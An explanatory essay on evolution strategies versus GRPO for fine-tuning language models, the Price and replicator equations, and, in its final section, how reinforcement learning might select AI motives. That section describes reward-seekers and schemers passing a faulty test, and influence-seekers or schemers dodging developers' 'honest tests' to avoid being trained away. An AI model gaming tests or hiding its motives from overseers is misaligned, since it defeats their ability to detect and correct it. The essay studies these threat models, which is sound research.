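Although the two searches took very different paths from the same start, they ended in one connected region of good solutions. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* reports tests of models whose weights were 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the way along the straight line from the ES solution to the GRPO one. Accuracy did not collapse in any of them, and some did better than both endpoints.

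### Most of the movement is a random walk

The large distance has a simple explanation. Consider a parameter that has no effect on the reward. In each round, ES changes it by

$$\Delta\theta = \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} Z_i\,\epsilon_i$$

where α is the step size, N the number of copies, εᵢ the noise in copy i and Zᵢ that copy's normalised score. Because this parameter does not affect the scores, its noise is unrelated to them, and the change is zero on average. But it is rarely exactly zero. Normalised scores have an average square of 1, so the sum has variance N and the change has variance α²/N. Changes in different rounds are independent, so their variances add up. Over T rounds and d such parameters, the expected squared distance is

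$$\mathbb{E}\,|\theta_T-\theta_0|^2 = \frac{\alpha^2\,T\,d}{N}$$

This is a random walk. The Qwen3-4B runs used α = 0.00075, N = 30 and 100 rounds per task, and d is about 4 billion. The formula needs no information about the tasks, yet it predicts the measured distances almost exactly:

| Rounds | Predicted distance | Measured distance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 86.6 | 87.28 |
| 200 | 122.5 | 122.76 |
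| 300 | 150.0 | 149.99 |
| 400 | 173.2 | 173.00 |

So nearly all the movement is noise. A useful change of length 1 adds only 1 to a squared distance of about 7,500.

To see how the model learns anything amid this noise, take a direction in which the loss is curved like a bowl, with curvature q. If x is the distance to the bottom, one round of ES gives approximately

$$x_{t+1} = \left(1-\frac{\alpha\sigma q}{\sigma_R}\right)x_t + \text{noise}$$

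where σ is the size of the noise in the copies and σ_R is the standard deviation of their rewards. Gradient descent follows the same equation without the noise. The term in brackets pulls x towards zero in every round, and this pull also limits how far the noise can build up.

If the pull removes 5 per cent of the remaining distance per round, the model has covered 99.4 per cent of the distance after 100 rounds. By then, the noise in this direction has levelled off at a standard deviation of about 0.0004. In a flat direction q is zero, so there is no pull. The noise there reaches 0.0014 after 100 rounds and keeps growing, but this does not affect the score on the task being trained.

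This is how 30 copies can train billions of parameters, provided the pretrained model is already so close to a good solution that only a few directions need correcting. From how the distance grew, the researchers estimated that 96 per cent of Qwen3-4B's dimensions behaved as if flat. The estimate for Llama-3.2-3B was 102 per cent, meaning that the model moved slightly further than a pure random walk would.

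Ba and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen-2.5 on school mathematics and found that larger models need fewer copies. Using 16 copies instead of 64 reduced the average reward by 0.035 for the 0.5-billion-parameter model, 0.005 for the 1.5-billion model and 0.003 for the 3-billion model. This fits the idea that larger pretrained models have more good solutions nearby, but three models from one family cannot establish a general rule.

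Ba and colleagues explain the method's success somewhat differently. They reset the weights that had changed least to their original values, and found that accuracy stayed broadly stable until they had undone a large majority of the changes. They conclude that a small set of large changes accounts for the gains. In Llama-3.2-3B, the largest 7 per cent of the changes made up 38 per cent of the squared distance the weights moved. But a random walk with bell-curve steps would give almost the same figure, 36 per cent. So the largest changes may mostly be the extremes of a random walk, and keeping them would still preserve a good share of the useful signal. The experiment shows that many of the changes are unnecessary, but not that ES found a special set of important parameters.

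### Does the noise erase other skills?

Changing a model's weights in a direction that doesn't affect its Countdown performance may still affect its general knowledge. Abdi and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-1.5B on Countdown and tracked its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible endings for everyday descriptions. Under ES, Countdown accuracy levelled off after about 200 rounds, but HellaSwag accuracy kept falling, to about 10 per cent below its best value. Under GRPO, HellaSwag accuracy stayed stable. They call the decline under ES "catastrophic forgetting" and attribute it to the size and breadth of the weight changes, which were about 1,000 times larger than GRPO's.

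The random-walk formula explains the timing. The program rescales the scores to the same spread in every round, so the steps in flat directions do not shrink when the model stops improving, and further training only adds noise.

Qwen3-4B gave mixed results after training on all four tasks. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by 3.7 points under ES and rose by 0.8 under GRPO. Its score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions, rose by 2.2 points under ES and fell by 1.3 under GRPO. Llama-3.2-3B showed more forgetting under ES than under GRPO. Under ES, its Countdown accuracy fell from 37.4 per cent just after training on that task to 20.3 per cent after training on the three later ones, while under GRPO it rose from 37.8 to 40.3 per cent. The Llama figures come from a single run of each method.

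Ba and colleagues dispute that moving the weights a long way must cause forgetting. In their experiments, ES moved the weights 41 to 44 times further than GRPO, yet the models mostly kept their general skills. After training on school mathematics, three models' average accuracy on five other kinds of task changed by +0.1, +1.5 and −0.5 points. They argue that Abdi and colleagues saw overfitting, since a model that trains for hundreds of rounds on 200 puzzles may adapt too closely to them. They also point out that the earlier evidence came from one model, one training task and one test of prior skills.

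Overfitting may have contributed, but it's unlikely to be the whole explanation. The random-walk formula depends on the number of rounds, not the number of training examples, so more data would not shorten the walk. The Qwen3-4B researchers also moved the original model in random directions and in the direction ES had taken. Performance on general tests fell in a similar way in both cases, even though a random direction cannot be overfitted to the training data.

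The models in Ba and colleagues' study also learned less. Their accuracy on the school mathematics problems changed by +2.9, +3.9 and −0.8 points, whereas Qwen3-4B gained more than 50 points on Countdown. When a model learns less, there is less opportunity for overfitting to harm it, regardless of what happens to the rest of the weights.

The findings are compatible if a model tolerates random movement up to some distance and deteriorates beyond it. In the Qwen3-4B runs, each noisy copy was about 95 from the centre, so the model could evidently still do the task at that distance. The centre drifted 87 in the first 100 rounds. When the researchers used 300 rounds per task, accuracy on the earlier tasks dropped sharply. The formula gives a total drift of 300 for that training. Training for the same number of rounds on different amounts of data would help to separate the effect of random movement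 from that of overfitting.

### One good answer or many

Accuracy on a single attempt can hide another difference between the methods. Pass@K is the chance that at least one of K independent answers is correct. If a model has probability p of answering a question correctly, its Pass@K on that question is

$$1-(1-p)^K$$

and the score on a test is the average over all questions. Suppose one model always solves half the questions and never solves the others. Its Pass@1 is 50 per cent, and so is its Pass@32. Another model solves each question 30 per cent of the time. Its Pass@1 is only 30 per cent, but its Pass@32 is almost 100 per cent.

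Ba and colleagues found that GRPO did better on a single attempt and ES did better over 32 attempts. Each cell in the table gives average Pass@1, then average Pass@32, in per cent. The last model was trained and tested on harder mathematics, while the others were trained on school mathematics and evaluated on six varied tests.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 41.0 / 80.2 | 42.9 / 79.9 | 41.5 / 80.9 |
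| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.1 / 78.6 | 47.1 / 77.0 | 45.9 / 80.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 60.1 / 83.0 | 61.0 / 81.5 | 59.6 / 83.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 47.7 / 77.4 | 52.9 / 78.0 | 49.9 / 78.9 |

One would expect GRPO's pattern from the way it updates the model. The model samples its more probable answers more often, so when they are correct, GRPO makes them even more probable, and rarer correct answers lose probability. In a run on Qwen-2.5-1.5B, GRPO substantially reduced the entropy of the model's token probabilities, a measure of how spread out they are, while ES changed it little.

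Ba and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason why ES might favour variety. Suppose one noisy copy of the model solves a question 90 per cent of the time and another solves it 10 per cent of the time. If each copy makes one attempt, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 91 per cent. If a single model with the average success rate of 50 per cent makes two attempts, the chance is 75 per cent. But ES merges the copies into one model after every round, and the proof that the merged model keeps this advantage requires its success rates to stay close to those of a reward-weighted mixture of the copies.

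The evidence that GRPO narrows a model's answers is stronger than the evidence that ES broadens them. After training on school mathematics, GRPO models scored below the original model on both Pass@16 and Pass@32 in 15 of 18 comparisons. The gains under ES are small, and some are hard to interpret. Nearly half of Llama's improvement at Pass@32 comes from GPQA, a science test with four options per question, where random guessing would almost always find the right answer within 32 attempts. On the harder mathematics, nearly all of the 1.5-point gain comes from solving one more of 30 problems in one competition and one more of 40 in another. ES may simply have changed the range of answers less than GRPO did.

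All these comparisons start both methods from the same weights and reward the same behaviour, so the differences come from the search procedures and their settings. The number of copies is an important setting because the squared distance of the random walk is inversely proportional to it. With the same step size and number of rounds, about 230,000 copies would reduce the distance on Countdown from 87 to GRPO's 1.00. The effects these studies attribute to ES are therefore partly due to using only 30 copies.

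### Evolution without a pretrained model

Using far more copies requires a way to run each one with less computation. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) introduced EGGROLL for this purpose. A weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has 16.8 million entries, and ordinary ES needs a separate random number for each entry in each copy. EGGROLL draws a column and a row of 4,096 random numbers each and multiplies them to produce a matrix of the same size, so each copy needs only 8,192 random numbers.

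The trick also saves computation. If W is the original matrix, ab⊤ the product of the column and the row, and u the input, then

$$(W+\sigma\,ab^{\top})\,u = Wu + \sigma\,a\,(b^{\top}u)$$

All the copies use the same W, so a graphics processor can compute Wu for all of them in one efficient operation, then add a correction for each copy that takes little compute. Sarkar and colleagues report that this makes training about a hundred times faster for billion-parameter models with large populations. Although each copy's noise has a very restricted form (rank one), the weighted sum over many copies isn't limited to that form.

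In September 2026, Kaya and Hashemi found that the restriction biases the average update away from the gradient of the smoothed reward. For small noise and a smooth reward, the main part of this bias is proportional to σ²/r, where r is the number of column-and-row products in each copy's noise. Smaller noise or more products therefore reduce it.

The cost in random error is tiny. When the reward is linear over the range of the noise, the expected squared error for an m-by-n matrix is proportional to

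$$mn + 1 + \frac{2(m+n+1)}{r}$$

EGGROLL adds the last term to ordinary ES. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix with r = 1, this term raises the error by 0.098 per cent.

EGGROLL tests each noise pattern twice, once added and once subtracted. Kaya and Hashemi's version, LOO-ROLL, saves work by testing each pattern once and comparing its score with the other copies' average score. In the same training time, LOO-ROLL did significantly better than EGGROLL in 11 of 14 fine-tuning experiments on models of up to 14 billion parameters, and significantly worse in none.

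Sarkar and colleagues pretrained a language model from random weights instead of fine-tuning an existing one, and designed it to be trained without gradients. It is a recurrent network, which reads text one character at a time and carries a summary forward, with six layers, each 256 numbers wide. Its weights are all 8-bit integers. It has no separate activation functions, the steps that let a network compute more than weighted sums, and instead relies on clipping numbers that exceed the 8-bit range. Backpropagation is poorly suited to such a network because rounding to whole numbers leaves the loss flat almost everywhere.

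They tried populations from 2 to 1,048,576 and found that pretraining needed large ones. The best model reached a test loss of 3.40 bits per byte of text, equivalent to giving the correct next byte a probability of about 9.5 per cent. A transformer that they trained with stochastic gradient descent reached 3.58 bits, or 8.4 per cent. The two models differ in architecture and number format as well as in training method, and the transformer's training lacked refinements such as Adam. The result shows that evolutionary search can pretrain a small language model, but not that it would be competitive at the scale of current models.

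The contrast between 30 copies and a million reflects how much less a model has to learn in fine-tuning than in pretraining. In the Countdown experiments, the program scored 30 copies in each of 500 rounds, giving 15,000 scores. Anyone with the original weights and the random seeds could rebuild the fine-tuned model from those scores, which would fill 60 kilobytes at four bytes each. Everything the model learned from this training had to come through that much data, which is enough to adjust skills it already has but far too little to convey a language and general knowledge. Pretraining by gradient descent, by contrast, computes a slope for every parameter from each batch of text, over trillions of tokens.

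The fine-tuned models also remain close to where gradient descent left them. In Ba and colleagues' experiments, ES moved the weights by 1.9 to 4.2 per cent of their length, and GRPO by 0.05 to 0.10 per cent. Thirty copies are enough because of the flat directions around those pretrained weights, and a network with random weights has no existing skills for the noise to preserve or erase. These experiments therefore do not show what knowledge or goals a large model would have if evolutionary search had trained it from the start.

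## Do natural selection and gradient training obey the same equation?

An evolutionary search (ES) and a gradient-based one (GRPO) can start from the same weights and move in almost perpendicular directions. The same equation might still describe both. The usual candidate is the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 to describe how the average value of a trait changes in a population.

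### The Price equation

Suppose a population contains several types. Type i has frequency $q_i$ and trait value $\theta_i$, which could be a height or the value of one network parameter. Its relative fitness $w_i$ is its reproductive success divided by the population's average, so the mean of w is 1. In the next generation the type's descendants have frequency $q_i w_i$, and their trait may differ from their parents' by $\Delta\theta_i$. Subtracting the old average from the new one gives

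$$\Delta\bar\theta = \sum_i q_i w_i(\theta_i+\Delta\theta_i) - \sum_i q_i\theta_i = \sum_i q_i(w_i-1)\,\theta_i + \sum_i q_i w_i\,\Delta\theta_i$$

Because the mean of w is 1, the sum containing $(w_i-1)$ is the covariance of fitness and trait. The result is the Price equation:

$$\Delta\bar\theta = \mathrm{Cov}(w,\theta) + \mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta\theta)$$

The covariance term is the effect of selection. It is positive when individuals with high trait values leave more offspring than average. The other term covers everything that makes offspring differ from their parents, such as mutation, and it gives more weight to parents with more offspring.

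If two equally common types have trait values 0 and 1 and fitnesses 1.0 and 1.1, the average fitness is 1.05 and the relative fitnesses are 0.952 and 1.048. If offspring match their parents exactly, the mean trait rises from 0.5 to 0.5 × 1.048 = 0.524. If 2 per cent of the fitter type's offspring instead mutate to the other type, the transmission term is 0.5 × 1.048 × (−0.02) = −0.010, and the mean rises only to 0.513.

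The trait can be a category, such as colour or shape, rather than a number. Mann's *The Price Equation Since Price* derives a version of the equation for this case, which tracks the whole distribution of types instead of an average.

### From covariance to gradient

To connect this to gradient descent, plot relative fitness against the trait and fit the best straight line. If the line has slope f, the covariance term equals f times the variance of the trait. In the example the slope is 0.095 and the variance is 0.25, which again gives a rise of 0.024. With several traits the same step gives the equation that Russell Lande introduced in 1979:

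$$\Delta\bar\theta = M f$$

Here f is the selection gradient, a list of slopes that show how fitness changes with each trait when the others stay fixed. M is a table of the traits' variances and covariances. For two traits, LibreTexts' *The Response of Multiple Traits to Selection* writes the equation out as

$$R_1 = V_1\beta_1 + V_{12}\beta_2, \qquad R_2 = V_2\beta_2 + V_{12}\beta_1$$

where R is the response, β the selection gradient, and V the additive genetic variance or covariance, roughly the part of the variation that offspring predictably inherit.

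The covariance $V_{12}$ can move a trait's average in the direction that lowers fitness. If fitness falls as the loss rises, the selection gradient at the point (2, 1) on the earlier bowl $L(a,b)=a^2+3b^2$ is proportional to (−4, −6). A population in which a and b vary equally and independently moves in the direction of steepest descent. But if each has variance 1 and their covariance is −0.8, the average moves in the direction (0.8, −2.8). The average value of a rises, although a lower a would be fitter, because individuals with a low b tend to have a high a.

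Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, argues that Lande's equation, with two additions, covers most learning algorithms as well:

$$\Delta\theta = Mf + b + \xi$$

He calls f the force and M the metric, because M rescales the force in each direction. The bias b contains other systematic changes, and ξ is noise that averages zero. ξ includes genetic drift (luck in who reproduces) and the random choice of training examples in stochastic gradient descent. The other terms compare as follows.

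| Process | Metric M | Force f | Bias b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Variances and covariances of traits | Slope of fitness on each trait | Differences between parents and offspring |
| Gradient descent | Learning rate, equal in all directions | Downhill slope of the loss | None |
| Newton's method | Inverse of the loss's curvature | Downhill slope of the loss | None |
| Adam | Learning rate divided by the recent size of each slope | Downhill slope of the loss | Momentum from earlier slopes |

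These choices of M lead to very different steps. From (2, 1), gradient descent moved to (1.6, 0.4). Newton's method divides the slopes, 4 and 6, by the curvatures, 2 and 6, and reaches the minimum at (0, 0) in one step. If the slopes have been steady, Adam with gradient descent's learning rate of 0.1 moves both parameters by about 0.1, to (1.9, 0.9).

Evolution strategies match Lande's equation exactly. The noisy copies form a population with the same variance σ² in every direction, and rearranging the formula for the smoothed reward $F_\sigma$ gives $\mathrm{Cov}(F,\theta)=\sigma^2\nabla F_\sigma$. The expected update of an evolution strategy is therefore proportional to Price's covariance term.

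The match with Newton's method is looser. Frank treats a population's covariance as an inverse curvature, since a narrow distribution is a sharply curved one. But Newton's method uses the curvature of the loss, not of the population's distribution. The two agree in some cases, such as the single mutating network with loss U = x² and β = 1, whose long-run variance of 0.5 was the inverse of the loss's curvature of 2. In CMA-ES, an evolution strategy that reshapes its noise as it learns, the covariance of the noise also tends towards the inverse curvature of the loss.

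A natural population need not adjust its variance to curvature the way Newton's method adjusts its metric. Suppose mutation adds variance m to an asexual population in each generation, while selection with curvature k removes about kV² from a variance of V. The two balance at $V=\sqrt{m/k}$. Quadrupling the curvature then halves the variance, whereas Newton's method would divide its metric by four. Strong selection can also use up the variation it acts on, so a population may stop responding to selection while the slope of fitness is still steep.

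Gradient descent also has no population from which to calculate M. Frank's derivation lets the population shrink towards a single point, where the fitted slopes become ordinary gradients. But the variances shrink too, and in Lande's equation a population without variance does not change. To recover gradient descent, Frank replaces the covariance with a learning rate that the programmer chooses.

### Following frequencies instead of weights

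In reinforcement learning, people often care more about how common a behaviour is than about individual weights. The biological counterpart is the replicator equation, which describes how the frequency $p_i$ of a type with growth rate $r_i$ changes over time:

$$\frac{dp_i}{dt} = p_i\,(r_i-\bar r)$$

This is Price's covariance term in continuous time, for a trait that equals 1 in members of type i and 0 in all others. *Natural Selection in the Wake of Catastrophe* (2026) uses the equation for populations under strong selection on existing variants. This form leaves out mutation, ecological interactions and genetic drift.

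If the growth rates of two types differ by Δ, the frequency p of the faster-growing type increases at the rate p(1 − p)Δ. The factor p(1 − p) is the variance of a trait that is either 0 or 1, so this is Lande's equation again. The log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), rise at the constant rate Δ.

When the growth rates are fixed, the replicator equation is also a form of gradient ascent on average fitness, provided that distance is measured in a particular way. The Shahshahani metric gives a small change in frequencies the squared length

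$$\sum_i \frac{(dp_i)^2}{p_i}$$

With two types, going from 1 to 2 per cent is about five times as long a step by this measure as going from 50 to 51 per cent. Among small changes of the same length, the one that raises average fitness most is proportional to $p_i(r_i-\bar r)$. Steepest ascent with this kind of distance is called the natural gradient. The result does not depend on which parameters a programmer used to describe the probabilities, because the length of a step depends only on how much the probabilities change. For small steps, the squared length is twice the KL divergence.

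This reading can fail when growth rates depend on what the rest of the population does. In rock-paper-scissors, each strategy does well only while the one it beats is common. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) shows that the strategies' frequencies cycle in this game under the replicator equation. A process that always increases a fixed function cannot return to where it started.

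Bayesian updating has the same form as one generation of selection. Hypotheses correspond to types, and the probability each hypothesis assigned to the data corresponds to its fitness. A Bayesian multiplies each hypothesis's prior probability by the probability it assigned to the data, then divides by the average. If two hypotheses start at 50 per cent and assigned the data probabilities of 0.50 and 0.55, the better one rises to 52.4 per cent, as the fitter type did in the earlier example.

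Multiplicative weights, a method for choosing repeatedly among fixed options, works similarly. After each round, it multiplies each option's weight by a factor that grows with the option's payoff, then rescales the weights to add up to one. *Can a Learner Regret Using a No-Regret Algorithm?* (2026) describes the replicator dynamics as the continuous-time counterpart of this method. Chastain and colleagues (2014) also found the method in a model of sexual populations. *The efficiency of information gain by natural selection* (McGee, Kosterlitz and colleagues, 2026) summarises their finding that weak selection on independently recombining positions in the genome implements multiplicative weights. The process balances accumulated fitness against entropy, which keeps it from settling on one variant too quickly.

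### Ordinary policy gradients treat rare behaviours differently

Reinforcement learning on language models normally follows an ordinary gradient in the weights, which doesn't give the replicator equation. The simplest case is a model with one parameter z, called a logit, that produces a behaviour with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If the behaviour earns Δ more reward than the alternative, the expected reward has slope p(1 − p)Δ with respect to z. Gradient ascent with a learning rate of 1 moves z at that rate. A change in z then changes p by a further factor of p(1 − p), so

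$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \big(p(1-p)\big)^2\Delta$$

The replicator has only one factor of p(1 − p). At a frequency of 1 per cent, the policy gradient is therefore about 100 times slower. With Δ = 1, these are the times that a behaviour needs to reach 50 per cent:

| Starting frequency | Replicator | Policy gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 2.2 | 13.3 |
| 1 per cent | 4.6 | 108 |
| 0.1 per cent | 6.9 | 1,013 |

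A higher learning rate would shorten all the times in the last column, but no fixed rate would make the columns proportional. The speed also depends on how the programmer writes the model. The usual design, with a separate logit for each of the two options, makes the policy gradient twice as fast for the same probabilities and rewards. The natural gradient removes this dependence and one factor of p(1 − p). *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) also notes that ordinary gradient ascent on such weights resembles the replicator equation and that natural gradient ascent recovers it.

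Hennes and colleagues use a guessing game to show how the extra factor slows learning. A player tries to match an opponent who plays heads for the first 40 per cent of the rounds and tails for the rest. By the time of the switch, the player has almost stopped choosing tails, so the policy gradient raises the logit for tails very slowly. When they added a third option that always loses, the policy gradient's regret (its shortfall against the best single option in hindsight) grew in proportion to the number of rounds, while the regret of Hedge, a form of multiplicative weights, stayed constant. Their method, NeuRD, restores the replicator's behaviour by skipping the step of the gradient that contains the extra factor.

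The replicator's speed makes updates noisier when a program learns from samples. An option with a probability of 1 per cent appears about once in 100 attempts, so the program has to multiply the effect of each appearance by about 100 to update the option's logit at the replicator's average rate. Morrill, Bowling and colleagues (2022), in *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics*, show that this correction cancels out in the policy gradient but not in NeuRD, so NeuRD's updates vary more.

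GRPO falls between the replicator equation and the plain policy gradient because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. If the behaviour has probability p and earns 1, while everything else earns 0, that standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). In the one-logit model with large groups of answers, the growth rate becomes (p(1 − p))^1.5, which is about ten times slower than the replicator when p is 1 per cent. At that probability, 92 per cent of groups of eight answers would contain no example of the behaviour and so provide no signal.

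The direction in which GRPO pushes a behaviour does depend on a covariance like Price's. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) shows that GRPO increases features that are more common among successful answers than among failed answers to the same question. If a fraction s of answers succeed, the covariance between the feature and the reward is

$$s(1-s)\,\big[P(\text{feature}\mid\text{success})-P(\text{feature}\mid\text{failure})\big]$$

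Suppose half the answers succeed, and a habit such as restating the question appears in 60 per cent of successes and 40 per cent of failures. The covariance between the habit and success is then 0.05, and GRPO will make the habit more common even if it only accompanies something else that contributes to success.

A real language model has no separate logit for each behaviour, because its behaviours share weights. Suppose the reward depends on two behaviours with log-odds $z_1$ and $z_2$, and let $F_1$ and $F_2$ be the slopes of expected reward with respect to each. A small gradient step then changes the log-odds in proportion to

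$$\Delta z_1 = K_{11}F_1 + K_{12}F_2, \qquad \Delta z_2 = K_{22}F_2 + K_{12}F_1$$

where $K_{12}$ measures how far the same weight changes raise both behaviours. This has the form of Lande's equation for two traits, and it has a similar consequence: a behaviour with no effect on reward can spread because it shares weights with one that is rewarded. But genetic covariance comes from differences between individuals, while K comes from the internal structure of a single model. Knowing one tells us nothing about the other.

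### What an identity can and cannot tell us

Frank describes his law as "simply a notational partition of change into specific parts". Without further restrictions on b, any update fits it, including one that makes the model worse. Suppose a faulty program moves the bowl's parameters from (2, 1) to (3, 2), raising the loss from 7 to 21. With M set to 0.1 in each direction, Mf is (−0.4, −0.6), so setting b to (1.4, 1.6) satisfies the equation. So the fact that natural selection and Adam both fit the law is not evidence that they will produce similar results.

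The Price equation has the same limitation, because it defines relative fitness as the growth in frequency that occurred. Concluding that a type was fit because it spread only restates the observation. Farzulla (2026), in *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism*, warns that calling every kind of persistence "fitness" afterwards makes the explanation circular. To predict anything, a researcher has to specify the growth rates and the rules of inheritance beforehand.

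An exact account of one generation is not enough to predict the next. The population of zeros and ones has the same mean (0.5) and variance (0.25) as a second population whose trait follows a bell curve. If the slope of fitness is also the same in both, both means rise by 0.024. But without mutation, the mean of the first population can never exceed 1, while the second already contains individuals above 1, so its mean can keep rising past that point. Each step requires a new value for the covariance, which the equation doesn't supply.

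A covariance between a trait and fitness does not show that the trait affects fitness. *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference* (2026) splits changes in average fitness into the causal effects of individual mutations. A key assumption of this method fails when fitness depends on the make-up of the population, because a mutation in one type then changes the fitness of the others.

Frank argues that a common notation still brings insight. It explains why the same measure of distance appears in genetics, statistics and machine learning, and it may help researchers in one field borrow methods from another. The notation also helps separate the effect of direct selection from other causes. If a trait spreads more than its covariance with fitness can explain, something else must have contributed. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) applies this kind of decomposition to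 traits measured in language models.

What we can infer from such a correspondence depends on how strong it is. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of correspondence: two names for one object, an exact reduction proved by a theorem, and an analogy that fails under known conditions. The paper is about game theory and reinforcement learning, but the distinction helps here too. One generation of selection and one Bayesian update are the same calculation under two names. A theorem connects the replicator equation with fixed growth rates to the natural gradient. Guarantees proved for one side of these pairs carry over to the other, as with the regret bound that the replicator shares with multiplicative weights.

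Ordinary policy gradients and the replicator equation are only analogous, and the analogy is worst for rare behaviours. For a behaviour found in one answer in a thousand, a replicator forecast of how quickly it would take over might be wrong by a factor of more than a hundred. This matters for arguments about goals because a goal that training might later strengthen could begin as a rare behaviour. Whether it spreads depends on how often it appears, what else earns reward alongside it and which weights it shares with other behaviours, none of which the general law specifies.

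## Does reinforcement learning select traits as natural selection does?

Reinforcement learning makes behaviour that earns reward more common, much as natural selection spreads traits that leave more offspring. The behavioral selection model (December 2025) uses this similarity to predict what advanced AI systems will aim at. It treats an AI system's decisions as the combined result of many "cognitive patterns", which are computations inside the network that affect what the system does, often only in certain situations. A pattern spreads if it causes behaviour that leads training to strengthen the pattern.

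For example, a network that controls a robot might contain a circuit that makes grabbing more likely when rubbish is in front of the camera. If grabbing rubbish earns reward, the update makes grabbing it more likely, partly by strengthening this circuit. One way to measure the circuit's influence is to disable it and calculate the KL divergence between the robot's action probabilities with and without it. The circuit has spread if this divergence is larger after training than before.

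The patterns that matter most for safety are motivations, which favour whatever actions the model expects to bring about some result X. X can be long-term power, a high reward or a closing bracket after every opening one, so a model can have motivations without any long-term plan. This definition fits every possible model, because X can simply be the action the model takes in each situation. As with the Price equation, researchers can use the description to make predictions only if they first name the candidate motivations and work out how each would score.

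### One reward, several motives

To work out the scores, the behavioral selection model uses a graph of causes and effects. For a coding agent, the main path through the graph is:

actions → tests passed and grader's approval → reward → influence after training → long-term consequences

Suppose a coding task has ten tests, one of which is faulty and accepts only a wrong answer, and the reward is the share of tests passed. A model that aims to write correct code, as the developers intended, earns 0.9. A reward-seeker earns 1.0 because it also passes the faulty test. So does a schemer, which wants a later outcome, such as the most paperclips possible in the distant future. It passes the faulty test because a low reward might lead training to weaken its influence. A model with no general aim can also earn 1.0 if it has learned one rule for ordinary tests and another for faulty ones.

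Suppose one model reasons in each of these four ways on four attempts at the task. GRPO gives the honest attempt a weight of −1.73 and each of the others +0.58. Once the honest reasoning has disappeared, all attempts earn 1.0, so all the weights are zero and the reward no longer favours one motive over another. Biologists call variants neutral when the differences between them do not affect fitness.

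A motive can also spread because its goal shares a cause with reward. For example, passing tests may raise both the reward and a number in a log file. A model with a motive to raise that number will pass the tests as long as that is the best way to raise it. If the model learns to edit the file directly, its reward stops rising and training stops favouring the motive. A motive's fitness can therefore change as the model becomes more capable, even if the reward function stays the same.

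Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* groups reward-seekers with other models that pursue their own influence or something that leads almost directly to it. An influence-seeker, for instance, wants to keep affecting what the model does and will give up reward to do so. Developers could try to tell these motives apart with an "honest test", in which they truthfully offer the model a high reward for behaviour they would not want. The table shows what a model would do if it had only one of these motives.

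| Motive | Faulty test in training | Honest test | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing correct code | Fails it | Declines the offer | Writes correct code |
| Reward | Passes it | Accepts | Probably acts as if training were still going on |
| Influence | Passes it | Declines, to avoid being withdrawn | Protects its influence |
| Long-term goal (schemer) | Passes it | Declines, for the same reason | Seeks long-term power |
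| Bundle of habits | Passes it | Depends on the habits | Often behaves as it did in training |

The honest test works only if the model believes the offer, and a reward-seeker might suspect that the developers will interrupt it and train the behaviour away. Developers who train against failed tests may teach the model to distrust such offers. They may also remove only the reward-seekers they can detect, leaving influence-seekers or schemers, which pass the test. Redwood Research therefore recommends keeping some good measures of misbehaviour out of training, but points out that a company racing its competitors may not want to keep discovering that its model is misaligned.

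Even "reward" can refer to different things. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the update strengthens an action at time t in proportion to its return:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Here r is the reward at each step and γ is a discount, at most 1, on later rewards. If an agent earns 2 points at step 1 and 3 points at step 5, an action at step 3 gets credit only for the points at step 5. Training could therefore favour a model that cares about the return from its current action rather than the reward for the whole episode. When the only reward comes at the end and there is no discount, the two aims produce the same behaviour. Redwood Research suggests that the narrower aim might be safer, because a model could hardly seize power with a single action. It has little confidence in the further argument that such a model would find it hard to collude with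 itself across many actions.

### What decides between equally fit motives

If several motives earn the same reward, other features of training determine which one a model ends up with, and arguments about these features support different motives. A single general aim might win because every environment strengthens it, while a habit that applies only to faulty tests gets stronger only when there are faulty tests. This favours both reward-seekers and schemers. There are many more possible long-term goals than forms of reward-seeking, which favours schemers. But a schemer has to reason from its goal to the need for a high reward, a step that reward-seekers can skip. If training never requires this extra reasoning, the model may lose it and become a reward-seeker. Habits are faster still, because they require no reasoning about goals.

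Nobody has a common unit for adding up these considerations. Models also don't reach the highest possible reward in practice. Many finish training without trying some of the hacks that would have been rewarded, so their behaviour stays closer to what they learned in pretraining. The intended motive can therefore survive even though it is not the fittest.

An update could change a model's beliefs instead of its motives. A model that wants to do what the developers want might lose reward for failing the faulty test. It might then learn to disregard their wishes, or it might come to believe that they want every test to pass, however odd the test. Both changes raise the reward equally, but only a model with the mistaken belief would stop forcing faulty tests to pass if the developers explained that they did not want this.

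### Does a model come to want its reward?

Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argued against expecting training to produce reward-seekers. On this view, reward shapes a model's circuits without becoming the model's goal. The training program uses the reward to compute an update, which strengthens the circuits that contributed to the rewarded action. For example, a circuit that grabs rubbish responds more strongly to rubbish after a reward, but it still doesn't respond to reward.

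Others make the same point by comparing reinforcement learning to breeding dogs. A dog that gets a biscuit for sitting may learn to want biscuits. But if you ask a hundred dogs to sit and breed only from those that do, after enough generations the dogs will sit on command, though none of them has ever had a biscuit. Critics reply that this analogy describes a genetic algorithm, whereas a method such as GRPO adjusts a single network. The correction is fair, but the main point still holds because neither procedure has to give the model anything it could enjoy.

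If reward shapes circuits step by step, the order of events also matters. A model might try a hack early in training, lose reward because the grader catches it, and then never try a subtler version that the grader would have missed. The subtler hack would have earned more reward, but training can't strengthen behaviour that never occurs. The causal graph leaves this out because it depicts one typical episode and not the updates that came before.

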